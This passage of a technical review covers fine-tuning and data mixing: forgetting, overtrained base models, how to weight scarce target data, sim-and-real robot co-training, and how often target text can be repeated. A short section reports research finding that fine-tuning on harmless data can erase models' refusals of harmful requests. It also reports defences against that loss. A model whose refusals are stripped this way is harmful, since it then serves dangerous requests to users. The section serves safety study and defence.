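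Mixing in generic text hardly changed the lowest target loss, and sometimes improved it, though models needed more steps to reach it. A developer who has suitable generic text therefore has little reason to leave it out. However, Bethune and colleagues measured forgetting only as loss on web text, and a model could keep that loss low while losing a specific behaviour that is rarely needed to predict web text.

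### Are heavily pretrained models harder to fine-tune?

More pretraining normally gives a better starting point for fine-tuning, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that too much can make the fine-tuned model worse, which they call catastrophic overtraining. Their main example is OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters and publicly released versions from throughout pretraining. Before instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterward it did about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on school science questions.

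Their explanation is that pretraining makes a model increasingly sensitive to any change in its parameters. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models, the damage grew with the number of pretraining tokens. A lower learning rate can compensate, but it sometimes leaves the model worse at the new task. They did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens.

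Rofin and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the learning rate during pretraining. Developers usually lower it towards the end, which improves the loss but lets the model settle where the loss curves more sharply. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, forgetting stayed level for most of pretraining and jumped when the learning rate began to fall. They acknowledge that this is a correlation. The final learning rate can't fully explain the effect, because Springer and colleagues found it in small models that all finished pretraining with a rate of zero. However, the longer runs in that experiment also spent more time lowering the rate, which may have contributed.

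Experiments that change pretraining support the view that curvature matters. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) kept the learning rate constant for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. These models scored 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best models trained with a falling rate before fine-tuning, but 0.3 and 1.1 points above them afterwards. Watts and colleagues used a training method that explicitly favours flatter regions. When they fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on code, its generic loss rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a conventionally pretrained model that had learned the code equally well. Ending pretraining with a short stage of the same method reduced forgetting by 31% in a billion-parameter model later trained on mathematics.

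It therefore seems that long pretraining makes some small models harder to fine-tune under common training schedules, and that changing the schedule can avoid the problem. Developers choosing a base model can benefit from comparing candidates after fine-tuning, since the ranking beforehand may be misleading.

### Losing refusals

Fine-tuning can erase behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, which developers train into a model during post-training. A hospital that adapts a chat model to write discharge letters would expect it to keep refusing them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that even fine-tuning data with no harmful content can disrupt the internal mechanism that produces refusals.

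Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, but the size of the effect varies widely. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics substantially weakened refusals in two open models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, though less than training on harmful data did. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues found comparatively modest losses from ordinary benign data. They argue that the danger depends on how the training changes the model's behaviour as well as on whether the content is harmful. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training on benign recordings raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%, depending on the model and the recordings. Those models could still recognise harmful requests internally but no longer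 refused them.

Inspecting the fine-tuning data is therefore not enough, and the developer has to test refusals again after fine-tuning, just as they would test accuracy. One way to reduce the damage is to protect the internal features involved in refusing. The method in *RefusalGuard* does this, and it preserved refusals much better than ordinary fine-tuning while remaining competitive on the mathematics.

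### More target data or a better base model?

The table estimates roughly how much of the reducible loss, the part above $E$, would disappear if the developer doubled either the target data or the investment in the base model. The percentages follow from the scaling laws fitted by Barnett and by Bethune and colleagues.

| Target text | Source of the constants | Doubling target data | Doubling the base model's pretraining or size |
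|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia of invented people | Barnett | 8% | 0.7% (pretraining) |
| Recent mathematics papers | Barnett | 4% | 8% (pretraining) |
| Mathematics problems | Bethune and colleagues | 12% | 4% (size) |
| Wikipedia | Bethune and colleagues | 1% | 9% (size) |

More target data helps most when the target contains things the pretraining data could not have taught, such as facts about invented people. Concept shift also calls for more target labels. A better base model helps most when the target resembles the pretraining data.

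These figures are rough. Barnett used tiny fine-tuning sets, and the confidence interval for the mathematics papers' transfer gap runs from 0 to 0.17. Bethune and colleagues' larger models also had proportionally more pretraining, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of size. The two kinds of doubling also rarely cost the same. Labelling another 200 X-rays might take a radiologist a few days, whereas doubling a pretraining run could cost millions of dollars, unless someone else has already released the better model.

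In *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated stock-ordering problem. They pretrained a model on synthetic data that encoded a manager's beliefs about demand. Fine-tuning on real sales added little when those beliefs were accurate, but was essential when they were wrong.

A developer can estimate both effects without assuming a formula. Fine-tuning the same base model on 50, 100 and then 150 of B's X-rays shows whether the loss is still falling, and fine-tuning a stronger base model on the same 150 shows how much the stronger model helps. Barnett's 750 runs together took less than a millionth of the compute of a large pretraining run, so compute is seldom the obstacle. Test data is scarce, though. With the remaining 50 X-rays as a test set, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of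 nearly 6 percentage points, so the developer could detect only a large difference between the two options.

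## How much weight should scarce target data get?

In fine-tuning, the model learns from the source first and the target afterwards. A developer can also train on both at once, and then has to decide how much each should count. With $n$ target examples and $m$ source examples, training minimises

$$s\,\hat R_T(h)+(1-s)\,\hat R_S(h),$$

where $\hat R_T$ and $\hat R_S$ are the model's average losses on the two samples. Developers usually do this by drawing each training example from the target data with probability $s$, which gives the same objective on average, so $s$ is the target share. Pooling the two datasets without weighting makes the target share $n/(n+m)$, which is tiny when target data are scarce.

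### Trading bias against variance

Suppose hospital B wants to know the average level of a blood marker among its patients, on a scale where individual values have a variance of 1. B has measured 25 patients and hospital A has measured 10,000, but the true average at A is 0.2 higher. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, use this kind of problem to show why weights matter. If B's sample average gets weight $s$ and A's gets $1-s$, the expected squared error is

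$$\frac{s^2}{n}+(1-s)^2\left(b^2+\frac1m\right),$$

where $b$ is the difference between the two true averages. An estimate from B's data has no bias but a lot of variance, which is random error due to the small sample. An estimate from A's data has almost no variance, but more patients from A would never remove its bias.

Using only hospital B's data gives a squared error of 0.04, and using only hospital A's gives 0.0401. Weighting them equally gives about 0.02, because halving each error divides its square by four, which leaves about 0.01 from each hospital.

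| Difference between hospitals | B's data only | A's data only | Pooled without weights | Best weights | Best target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.040 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.038 | 96% |

Pooling wastes B's data because 25 patients out of 10,025 have almost no influence on the average. When the difference is 1, pooling is about 25 times worse than ignoring A, and even the best weights barely improve on using B's data alone.

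The error with the best weights simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{n+n_A},\qquad n_A=\frac{1}{b^2+1/m},$$

so A's archive is worth $n_A$ extra patients from B. With a difference of 0.2, it is worth 25 patients, and would still be worth only 25 if A had measured ten million. With a difference of 1, it is worth one. The value of A's archive also depends on how much data B already has. Twenty-five extra patients halve the error if B has 25, but reduce it by only 9% if B has 250.

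But B doesn't know $b$. The difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of 0.2, so B could easily mistake a true difference of 0.2 for no difference. Jain and colleagues therefore choose the weight by testing on held-out target data, which uses up some of the scarce examples.

They also propose a formula for predicting the results of mixing in more complicated models. Let $E_T(n)$ be the excess loss on the target after training on $n$ target examples alone, and $E_S(m)$ the excess loss on the target after training on $m$ source examples alone. For a mixture,

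$$E(s)\approx(1-s)^2E_S(\infty)+\Big[(1-s)^2\big(E_S(m)-E_S(\infty)\big)^{1/\beta}+s^2E_T(n)^{1/\beta}\Big]^{\beta}.$$

When $\beta=1$, this has the same form as the formula for the blood marker. A developer can fit the quantities on the right-hand side by training on each dataset separately, then estimate the best target share before training on any mixture. The predictions were fairly accurate for film reviews from two websites, for two image sets with no classes in common, and for cancer outcomes in women and men.

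### When more source data makes the model worse

A little source data can help even if a lot of it hurts. Suppose the hospitals differ by 0.3 and B pools the data without weights. Adding seven of A's patients to B's 25 lowers the expected error from 0.040 to 0.036, because the reduction in variance outweighs the small bias. Adding 100 raises it to 0.066, and with unlimited data from A it approaches 0.09. Doing worse than with B's data alone is called negative transfer, and it depends on the amount of source data as well as on how much the hospitals differ.

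De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained a network to tell birds from cats in upright photographs and added rotated photographs as source data. With small rotations, more source data steadily reduced the error. With rotations of 60 or 135 degrees, the error fell and then rose. Some shifts did no harm with any amount of source data they tried. For example, ImageNet images kept improving a CIFAR-10 classifier, though more slowly than extra CIFAR-10 images did.

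To fix this, the developer needs to know which examples come from the source. When De Silva and colleagues treated all the data as one dataset, the error rose even with data augmentation or pretraining. When they marked which examples came from the source and tuned the weight on the target, the error no longer rose. For the three pairs of datasets whose best weights they plotted, the best target weight was close to 1 but never exactly 1.

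Byrd and Lipton found that weights lose their influence in large networks, but De Silva and colleagues suggest that theirs still mattered because the training loss never quite reached zero. They also lowered the error by drawing half or three quarters of each training batch from the target data. Batches drawn at random from the pooled data would have contained very few target examples.

### A bound for classifiers

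For classifiers, there is no single number like $b$ that measures the difference between hospitals. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replace it with two quantities. One is a divergence, which measures how much the shift in inputs could matter to the models under consideration:

$$D=2\max_{h,h'}\big|P_S[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-P_T[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\big|.$$

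Here $h$ and $h'$ range over all the models that training could produce. If two models disagree on 14% of X-rays at hospital A and 50% at hospital B, the divergence $D$ is at least 0.72. A difference between the hospitals doesn't add to $D$ if it never changes how often any two models disagree.

The other quantity is the joint error, the lowest total error that any single model achieves on the two distributions:

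$$\lambda=\min_h\,[R_S(h)+R_T(h)].$$

If $\lambda$ is large, no available model works well at both hospitals. This happens, for instance, when their radiologists use conflicting definitions of pneumonia.

For any model $h$, Ben-David and colleagues prove that

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+\tfrac12D+\lambda.$$

The proof compares $h$ with the model $h^*$ that achieves the joint error. At B, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most $D/2$ higher at B than at A. At A, the two models can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors there. Adding these up gives the bound.

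In the portable X-ray example, a model that reads the mark in the corner is wrong in 5% of cases at A and 50% at B, and a model that reads the lungs is wrong in 10% at both. If these are the only two models and their errors are independent, they disagree on 14% of cases at A and 50% at B, so $D/2$ is 0.36. The joint error is 0.20, the sum of the lung model's errors at A and B. The bound on error at B is then 61% for the model that reads the mark, fairly close to its true error of 50%, and 66% for the model that reads the lungs, whose true error is 10%. Only the source error differs between the two bounds, so the model that does worse at B has the lower bound.

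The developer can approximate the divergence without labels from B by training a classifier to tell the hospitals' images apart. Estimating the joint error is harder because it requires labels from B. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough target labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source model.

### Should source data ever get no weight?

A second bound covers training on both datasets with target share $s$. Leaving aside the error in estimating $D$, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

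$$R_T(\hat h)\le R_T(h_T^*)+4\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{(1-s)^2}{m}}\;\sqrt{2v\ln(2(n+m+1))+2\ln\tfrac8\delta}+2(1-s)\left(\tfrac12D+\lambda\right).$$

Here $\hat h$ is the model with the lowest weighted training error, and $h_T^*$ is the best available model for the target. The VC dimension $v$ is the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way, which measures how flexible they are. The term with the square roots corresponds to variance, and the last term corresponds to bias.

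With $A=\tfrac12D+\lambda$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is lowest with no weight on the source when

$$n\ge\frac{v}{A^2}.$$

If all the weight is on the target, moving a small amount $\epsilon$ to the source lowers the variance term by about $\epsilon\sqrt{v/n}$ and raises the bias term by $\epsilon A$. Once $n$ passes the threshold $v/A^2$, the increase in bias is larger than the reduction in variance. For example, with $v=1{,}601$ and $A=0.715$, the threshold is about 3,130 target examples. Beyond that, the bound is lowest with no source data, even if the supply is unlimited.

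The blood marker has no such threshold, because moving $\epsilon$ of the weight to the source adds $\epsilon^2b^2$ of squared bias but removes about $2\epsilon/n$ of variance. Giving the source a small enough weight therefore always helps. Jain and colleagues connect this to Stein's paradox, a classical result that moving an estimate of several averages a carefully chosen amount towards an arbitrary point reduces its expected error.

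The threshold may therefore reflect the bound's worst case rather than what usually happens. In a simple example with bell curves, De Silva and colleagues found that the bound was far above the true error and did not reproduce the error's initial fall and later rise. The bound was a better guide to the effect of weights in Ben-David and colleagues' own experiments, which used reviews of other products to help classify clothing reviews as positive or negative. The best weight on the target data rose with the number of clothing reviews, and with enough of them, it was best to use no other reviews.

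In practice, the disagreement matters little. If B had measured 2,500 patients and the hospitals differed by 1, the best weight on A's data would be 0.04%, and using it would reduce the error by 0.04%. A developer who has to estimate the weight could easily add more error than that with a slightly wrong estimate, so a weight of zero is sensible.

### Simulated and real robots

Robotics is a good test of these ideas because real demonstrations are expensive, while a simulator can produce thousands automatically. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to use camera images to push a T-shaped block into a given position. A person steered the arm to produce the real demonstrations, and a planning program produced the simulated ones. The model was a diffusion policy, which learns to remove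 random noise from demonstrated movements. To control the robot, it starts with noise and turns it into a movement step by step.

With 10 real demonstrations, training on real data alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the best mixture with simulated data succeeded in 14. With 50, the best mixture raised success from 10 to 19 out of 20. With 150, real data alone scored 20 out of 20, and adding simulated data made no clear difference. The best mixtures' scores are somewhat inflated because each was picked from several, but with 10 or 50 real demonstrations every mixture beat real data alone. The perfect score is less informative than it looks, since a policy that succeeds 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of scoring 20 out of 20.

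The share of target data mattered most with 10 real demonstrations. Success dropped sharply as that share approached zero, so even a small proportion of real data was very valuable. The exact share mattered less with 2,000 simulated demonstrations than with 500.

To run more trials, Wei and colleagues replaced the real world with a second simulator that had different lighting and physics. More source demonstrations improved success only up to a ceiling, and raising that ceiling required more target demonstrations. The worked example has the same kind of ceiling, since A's archive is never worth more than $1/b^2$ patients. On new target demonstrations, the squared error of the predicted movements was roughly proportional to $m^{-0.285}n^{-0.587}$, so doubling the source data reduced the error by about 18%, and doubling the target data reduced it by about 33%.

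The simulated demonstrations seem to have helped mainly by covering situations that the real ones missed. Wei and colleagues took a policy trained on 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations and looked for the training examples most similar to each of its decisions. When the policy ran on the real robot, most of these examples came from real demonstrations, although simulated examples were ten times as common in the training data. The simulated ones appeared in situations that the real demonstrations didn't cover. Once simulation covers those situations, adding more simulated data helps little.

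*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by removing all real demonstrations in which the object started in the middle of the workspace. Simulated demonstrations that covered the middle raised success there from 11% to 28% on a robot arm and from 43% to 100% on a humanoid.

Across six tasks with 20 or 50 real demonstrations each, adding simulated data raised average success from 45.3% to 83.2%. Much of the gain came from closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%, but the other five tasks still improved by 27 percentage points on average. Simulated data built before anyone had chosen the real tasks also helped, raising average success to 76.8%. In a separate experiment on moving objects between containers, even with 400 real demonstrations, mixing in simulated data worked better than using real data alone, so the 150 that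 sufficed for pushing a block are not a general threshold.

Wei and colleagues also found that pretraining on simulated data and then fine-tuning on real data did worse than mixing the two, and that fine-tuning a policy after mixing did not consistently help. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that mixing beat pretraining followed by fine-tuning on three tasks, with success rates of 92.5% against 77%, 49.5% against 21.5%, and 26% against 22.5%. Each of these policies learned a single task, so the results may not carry over to robots pretrained on many tasks.

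### Why perfect rendering made a robot worse

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, success improved considerably when the simulator's physics matched the target exactly. Success fell slightly when only the images matched exactly, but giving the policy a label for each example's environment reversed that drop.

A formula that Lei and colleagues derive explains why. Let $f_T(x)$ and $f_S(x)$ be the best predictions for input $x$ in the target and the source. For a model that minimises squared error on a mixture, the best prediction is

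$$f(x)=\frac{s\,p_T(x)\,f_T(x)+(1-s)\,p_S(x)\,f_S(x)}{s\,p_T(x)+(1-s)\,p_S(x)}.$$

Under covariate shift, $f_T$ and $f_S$ are the same, so an ideal model predicts correctly whatever the share of target data, without having to identify which environment it is in. When Wei and colleagues removed the difference in physics, matching the images did improve success.

Under concept shift, $f_T$ and $f_S$ differ. Suppose the robot should push a block 10 mm in reality but 14 mm in the simulator, and both environments produce the same image equally often. With a target share of 25%, the prediction is 13 mm, which is wrong in both. A diffusion policy is trained to reproduce the whole range of demonstrated movements, so it would instead produce the simulated push about three times in four. A more flexible network could not fit both answers either, which is one reason the target share can still matter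 in large models.

If the source images look different from real ones, $p_S(x)$ is close to zero for real images and the formula gives the answer for real data. A label showing where each image came from has the same effect because it becomes part of the input. In the hospital example, if A and B define pneumonia differently, the developer could tell the model which hospital each X-ray came from, but the model would still need X-rays with B's diagnoses to learn B's definition.

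The policies learned to tell the environments apart and kept that information through to the last layer before the output. A simple classifier could identify the environment with 100% accuracy from their internal representation of the images, and with 74% to 93% accuracy from that last layer.

The formula does not explain how simulated data can help a policy that can distinguish the real world from simulation. Lei and colleagues argue that the policy's internal representations of the two environments must be similar enough for it to transfer what it learned, but different enough for it to adjust its actions. In tests with two simulators, success usually rose with the similarity of the representations, with a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.8. The correlation could be negative when the environments differed only in physics and so looked alike. On two of the three tasks, policies did worse when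 only the physics differed than when both physics and appearance did.

This suggests combining a label with alignment, which is training that brings the rest of the representation closer together and is also used when target data is unlabelled. On real robots, Lei and colleagues ran 30 trials of each of three tasks and reported results for several target shares. At the best share for each task, ordinary mixing succeeded in 46 of 90 trials, against 25 for real data alone. Adding only the label also gave 46, adding only alignment gave 43, and adding both gave 56. Averaging the predictions of the policy trained with both, with and without the label, gave 63. The label alone may not have helped because real and simulated images already looked different.

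### Choosing the target share

When source data are much more plentiful than target data, Lei and colleagues suggest searching for the target data's share between $n/(n+m)$, the share that pooling would give, and $\sqrt{n/m}$. With $n = 50$ target and $m = 3{,}000$ source demonstrations, this range is 1.6% to 13%. Their best results came from shares between 1.6% and 30%.

The rule does not work everywhere. For Maddukuri and colleagues' 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of moving a cup, it gives a range of 2% to 14%. The best of the shares they tried was 1%, and lowering it further cut success from 95% to as little as 60%. For the blood marker, the rule gives a range of 0.25% to 5%, but the best share is 50% when the hospitals differ by 0.2 and 96% when they differ by 1. The rule uses only the amounts of data. Lei and colleagues advise a higher share for a larger shift but give no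 formula for how much higher. A developer therefore has to try several shares and compare them on held-out target data.

### Using only the helpful parts of the source

A single weight treats all source data as equally useful. In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the weight fixed and changed which simulated demonstrations they used. They had 10 successful real runs for each of three tasks, and used gradients to estimate which simulated demonstrations would make those runs more likely. They selected 600 of the 1,200 available, avoiding ones whose effects were too similar.

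Average success over 40 trials per task was 16.7% with real data alone and 25.8% with all the simulated data added. Adding a random half of the simulated data also gave 25.8%, but adding the selected half gave 85.8%. Zhu and colleagues used the same target share for every selection method, so tuning it might have narrowed this gap, but closing it would have required a gain of 60 percentage points.

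Even a demonstration of the wrong task can contain useful movements. In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to sort red and blue blocks into two bins, using 50 correct demonstrations and 200 that put every colour in the wrong bin, a clear example of concept shift. Trained on the 50 correct demonstrations alone, the robot put 61.0% of blocks in the right bin, compared with only 22.7% for the best mixture of the two sets. The mixture made the robot grasp and place blocks more reliably, but it usually placed them in the wrong bin.

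A diffusion policy settles the overall plan, such as which bin to use, when there is a lot of noise to remove, and refines the details of the movement when there is little. Using the misleading demonstrations only at low noise levels separated these two skills and raised success to 93.3%.

In the task of pushing a T-shaped block, the two environments required similar plans but different fine movements, so the researchers used the simulated data only at high noise levels. In 200 trials per policy with a second simulator as the target, this gave success rates of 87.0% with one cutoff for the whole dataset and 93.5% with a separate cutoff for each example. Both were better than the best mixture with a single weight.

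## How often can scarce target text be repeated?

Giving scarce target text a larger share of training means repeating it. With $U$ unique target tokens, $D$ training tokens in total and a target share of $s$, the repetition count is

$$r=\frac{sD}{U}.$$

Suppose hospital B has 50 million tokens of discharge letters and trains a model on 10 billion tokens in total, with web text making up the rest. Fifteen passes over the letters come to 750 million tokens, so the target share is 7.5%. With 500 million tokens of letters, the same share would take only 1.5 passes. The model learns little about discharge letters if the share is too small, and memorises the ones it has if the share is too large.

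### Four passes or fifteen?

A common rule of thumb limits repetition to about four passes. It comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who repeated the entire training set. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, tested what happens when only the target text repeats and the generic text is always new. They did more than 2,000 training runs on models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. The targets included German, French and Swahili, each mixed with English, as well as mathematics, Wikipedia and scientific papers.

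The best repetition count rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, depending on the model and the amount of target text. In separate runs that combined Wikipedia with scientific papers, it reached about 30 for the smallest collections. The share of target text in the training data was a much poorer guide than the repetition count. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for the smallest model but 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. The larger model trained on about five times as many tokens, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes over the German text if they refer to the end of training. Tests of the larger model stopped at about that number of passes, so its true optimum may be higher.

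The four-pass rule and the 15 to 20 passes in the newer work measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes were nearly as good as the same amount of new text. Further passes still brought worthwhile gains up to about 16, and the gains ended at around 40. In the newer work, 15 to 20 passes gave the lowest loss for a fixed total amount of training.

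In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) held the target share of the training mixture fixed and replaced unique target text with repeats. Four passes over a collection of mathematics were almost as good as one pass over four times as much text. With Wikipedia, the loss rose sharply after two passes.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) provides more direct evidence that generic text makes repetition safer. The company DatologyAI pretrained a billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, including a collection of about 300 million tokens on a specialised subject. When the collection made up 5% of the training text, the model read it about 33 times. When models were fine-tuned on such a collection alone, their loss on held-out text began to rise after about five passes. During fine-tuning, the model that had already read the collection 33 times still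 overfitted less than one that had not seen it before.

Generic text probably acts as a regulariser. Memorising a letter requires fitting the model's parameters to details peculiar to that letter. If most of each batch is web text, the gradient steps on that text tend to undo changes that make the web text harder to predict. Patterns that recur across many letters are reinforced more consistently, so they are more likely to survive.

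Repetition can still waste compute when the repeated text has no special value. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes a 344-million-parameter model for which 10% of the training compute went to repeated documents from an ordinary web corpus. At the most damaging number of repeats, it did only as well as a model trained without repeats using 67% as much compute.

### A scaling law for repeated text

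Sedova and colleagues summarise their results in a formula for the loss on the target. It first converts the repeated target text into an equivalent amount of new target text:

$$D_T=U\left[1+r_1\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right].$$

The 1 in the brackets is the first pass, which counts in full. The rest is the value of the later passes, and the constant $r_1$, fitted to the experiments, controls how quickly that value declines from one pass to the next. However many passes there are, the text never counts for more than $1+r_1$ times its size in new text.

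The next step adds the generic text:

$$D_{\text{eff}}=(1-s)D+\tau D_T.$$

Here $(1-s)D$ is the number of generic tokens, which count in full because they never repeat. The constant $\tau$ is the value of a new target token relative to a generic one. The predicted loss is then

$$L=E+\frac{A}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}}+\gamma s,$$

where $E$ is the loss that no amount of data can remove, $A$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly more data reduce the rest, and $\gamma s$ is a cost that grows with the target share.

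An example with invented values of $r_1=10$ and $\tau=4$ shows how this produces a best repetition count. Hospital B has 50 million tokens, and the training run uses 10 billion.

| Passes | Target share | Value of the letters, in passes over new text | Effective data, billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.0 | 10.15 |
| 4 | 2% | 3.6 | 10.52 |
| 15 | 7.5% | 8.5 | 10.96 |
| 30 | 15% | 10.5 | 10.59 |
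| 60 | 30% | 11.0 | 9.19 |

Each extra target token replaces a generic one, which is worth 1. After $r$ passes, the target token is worth $\tau e^{-(r-1)/r_1}$. The two are equal at

$$r=1+r_1\ln\tau,$$

or about 15 passes with these numbers. The last term in the loss then shifts the optimum somewhat.

The formula predicts the best target share much better than one that treats repeated tokens as new. Sedova and colleagues fitted it to the first half of training and used it to choose the target share for the second half. They measured waste as the percentage of tokens a developer would have saved by knowing the best share. The median waste was 26%, compared with 88% for the formula that ignores repetition. Predicting the best share for a larger model than any used in the fit was harder, with 24% of tokens wasted when the target was mathematics and 58% when it was German.

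One thing the formula cannot represent is overfitting during a run. At a fixed target share, longer training always increases the effective data, so the predicted loss always falls. In the experiments, it often fell and then rose. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, make the same criticism of the earlier formula by Muennighoff and colleagues. For models that repeat their entire dataset, they let repeated tokens count in full but add a penalty of

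$$P\,(r-1)\,\frac{N}{U},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ is a fitted constant. Doubling the model's size or halving the amount of unique text doubles the penalty. In a more flexible version, the penalty grows faster than in proportion to the number of extra passes.

They tested the flexible version by training models with the settings it predicted would be best. With 250 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, those settings were 700 million parameters and five passes, and the loss was 3.13. The settings from a scaling law that ignores repetition were 280 million parameters and 12 passes, and the loss was 3.23. The penalty also depends on the training settings. Strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training, reduced $P$ by about 70%. Sedova and colleagues used weak weight decay and did not tune it, so their best repetition counts might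 change with better settings.

### Larger models and longer runs

Larger models memorise repeated text sooner. When Sedova and colleagues gave every model the same share of German, the largest began to overfit while the smallest were levelling off or still improving. But the larger models reached a lower loss before overfitting, so a shortage of target text was not a reason to choose a smaller model.

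For a fixed training length, the best number of repetitions falls as models grow. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web text in training runs of 3.7 billion tokens. The best number was about 24 for a model with 30 million parameters and about 5 for models with 757 million and 1.17 billion parameters.

Developers usually train larger models on more text, though. When Li and colleagues kept the number of training tokens per parameter constant, the best repeat count rose slightly with model size but was still only 5 to 6 for mathematics and 3 to 4 for medical text. The best count was higher for kinds of text with a lower loss (correlation −0.94), but they tested only four kinds, so some other difference between the kinds could explain the pattern.

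Li and colleagues found 3 to 6 passes best, while Sedova and colleagues found up to 20, possibly because Li and colleagues' collections were larger relative to the run. Their unique target text made up 2.5% to 10% of all training tokens, compared with 0.5% for hospital B's letters. Fifteen passes over a collection of 10% would not fit into the run. But varying the fraction between 2.5% and 10% hardly changed the best number of passes, so this may not be the whole explanation.

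Li and colleagues found that models tolerated the most passes when the learning rate stayed constant, and fewer the earlier in training it started to fall. Sedova and colleagues kept it constant, so 15 to 20 passes may be too many for a developer who lowers it. The learning rate doesn't explain why the two groups disagree, because Li and colleagues also kept it constant in their main experiments.

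Short pilot runs are therefore misleading. Suppose hospital B tests a target share of 7.5% in a run one sixteenth of the full length. The pilot would go through the letters less than once, whereas the full run would go through them 15 times. Zhou and colleagues recommend shrinking the collection by the same factor as the run, so the pilot would use only about 3 million tokens of letters. For their largest model and the Wikipedia articles, the best share in such a pilot was within 10 percentage points of the best share in the full run, compared with 85 points off in a pilot that used the whole collection. Shrinking the collection did not help the 30-million-parameter model, which had too little unique text left to learn from.

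Using a smaller model for the pilot is risky as well. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) tested seven repetition counts with 100 million target tokens. The target share was fixed at 80%, so more passes also meant a longer run. For a model with 520 million parameters, the best count was 8 for medical papers and 12 for legal cases. Using the counts that were best for an 80-million-parameter model instead raised the loss by 0.85 for medical papers and 2.49 for legal cases.

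They got better results by measuring how the loss at each repetition count changed across three small models and using that trend to choose three candidates for the large one. Both shortlists contained the best count. This method, including the small models, would have taken about a third of the compute needed to test all seven counts on the large model.

### A looser filter can beat more repetition

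If the target text comes from a filter, the developer can also reduce repetition by letting more text through. Sedova and colleagues scored web documents with a quality classifier and trained models with about 100 million parameters on documents from different score bands. The top 1% contained 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss with this band was 2.80, compared with 2.33 for documents between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

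The gap probably overstates the looser filter's advantage, because the smallest target share in this experiment was 10%. At that share, a model trained on 30 billion tokens makes about 115 passes over the top 1%. With a share of 1.5%, it would have made 17 passes and might have done much better.

Other comparisons, however, support the general point that better documents help, but a filter can be too strict if it leaves so little text that the model has to keep repeating it. Documents between the 95th and 99th percentiles gave the lowest loss for the first 5 billion training tokens, after which the broader band from the 90th to the 99th did better. With ten times as much text in each band, the narrower band stayed ahead for all 30 billion tokens. When every band contained the same amount of text, the strictest filter was best throughout.

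Mizrahi and colleagues found that looser filters work better for longer runs, even when text is unlimited. Having to repeat text is another reason to loosen the filter as runs get longer.

### Replay can improve the target task itself

Ordinary fine-tuning uses only target text, so there is no generic text to limit memorisation. Developers sometimes add some generic text back to prevent forgetting. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that this replay can also improve target performance, even though it makes the fine-tuning data less like the target.

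Kotha and Liang's main experiments used models with 150 million parameters and 4 million target tokens. The generic data were web text, and the targets were FineMath (mathematics), StarCoder (code) and Flan (instructions with responses). Every run used 4 billion tokens, so more replay during fine-tuning meant less pretraining. They tuned the learning rate and the repetition count for ordinary fine-tuning, which could make 64 passes over the target data before overfitting.

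Because a small change in loss is hard to interpret, they converted it into data efficiency. They first trained reference models with 4 million to 64 million target tokens, spread evenly through training, and fitted a curve $\hat L(U)=aU^b+c$ to the losses. Reading the curve backwards gives the number of target tokens that the reference method would need to reach any given loss. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches loss $L_1$ and fine-tuning with replay reaches $L_2$, the gain in data efficiency is

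$$\frac{\hat L^{-1}(L_2)}{\hat L^{-1}(L_1)}.$$

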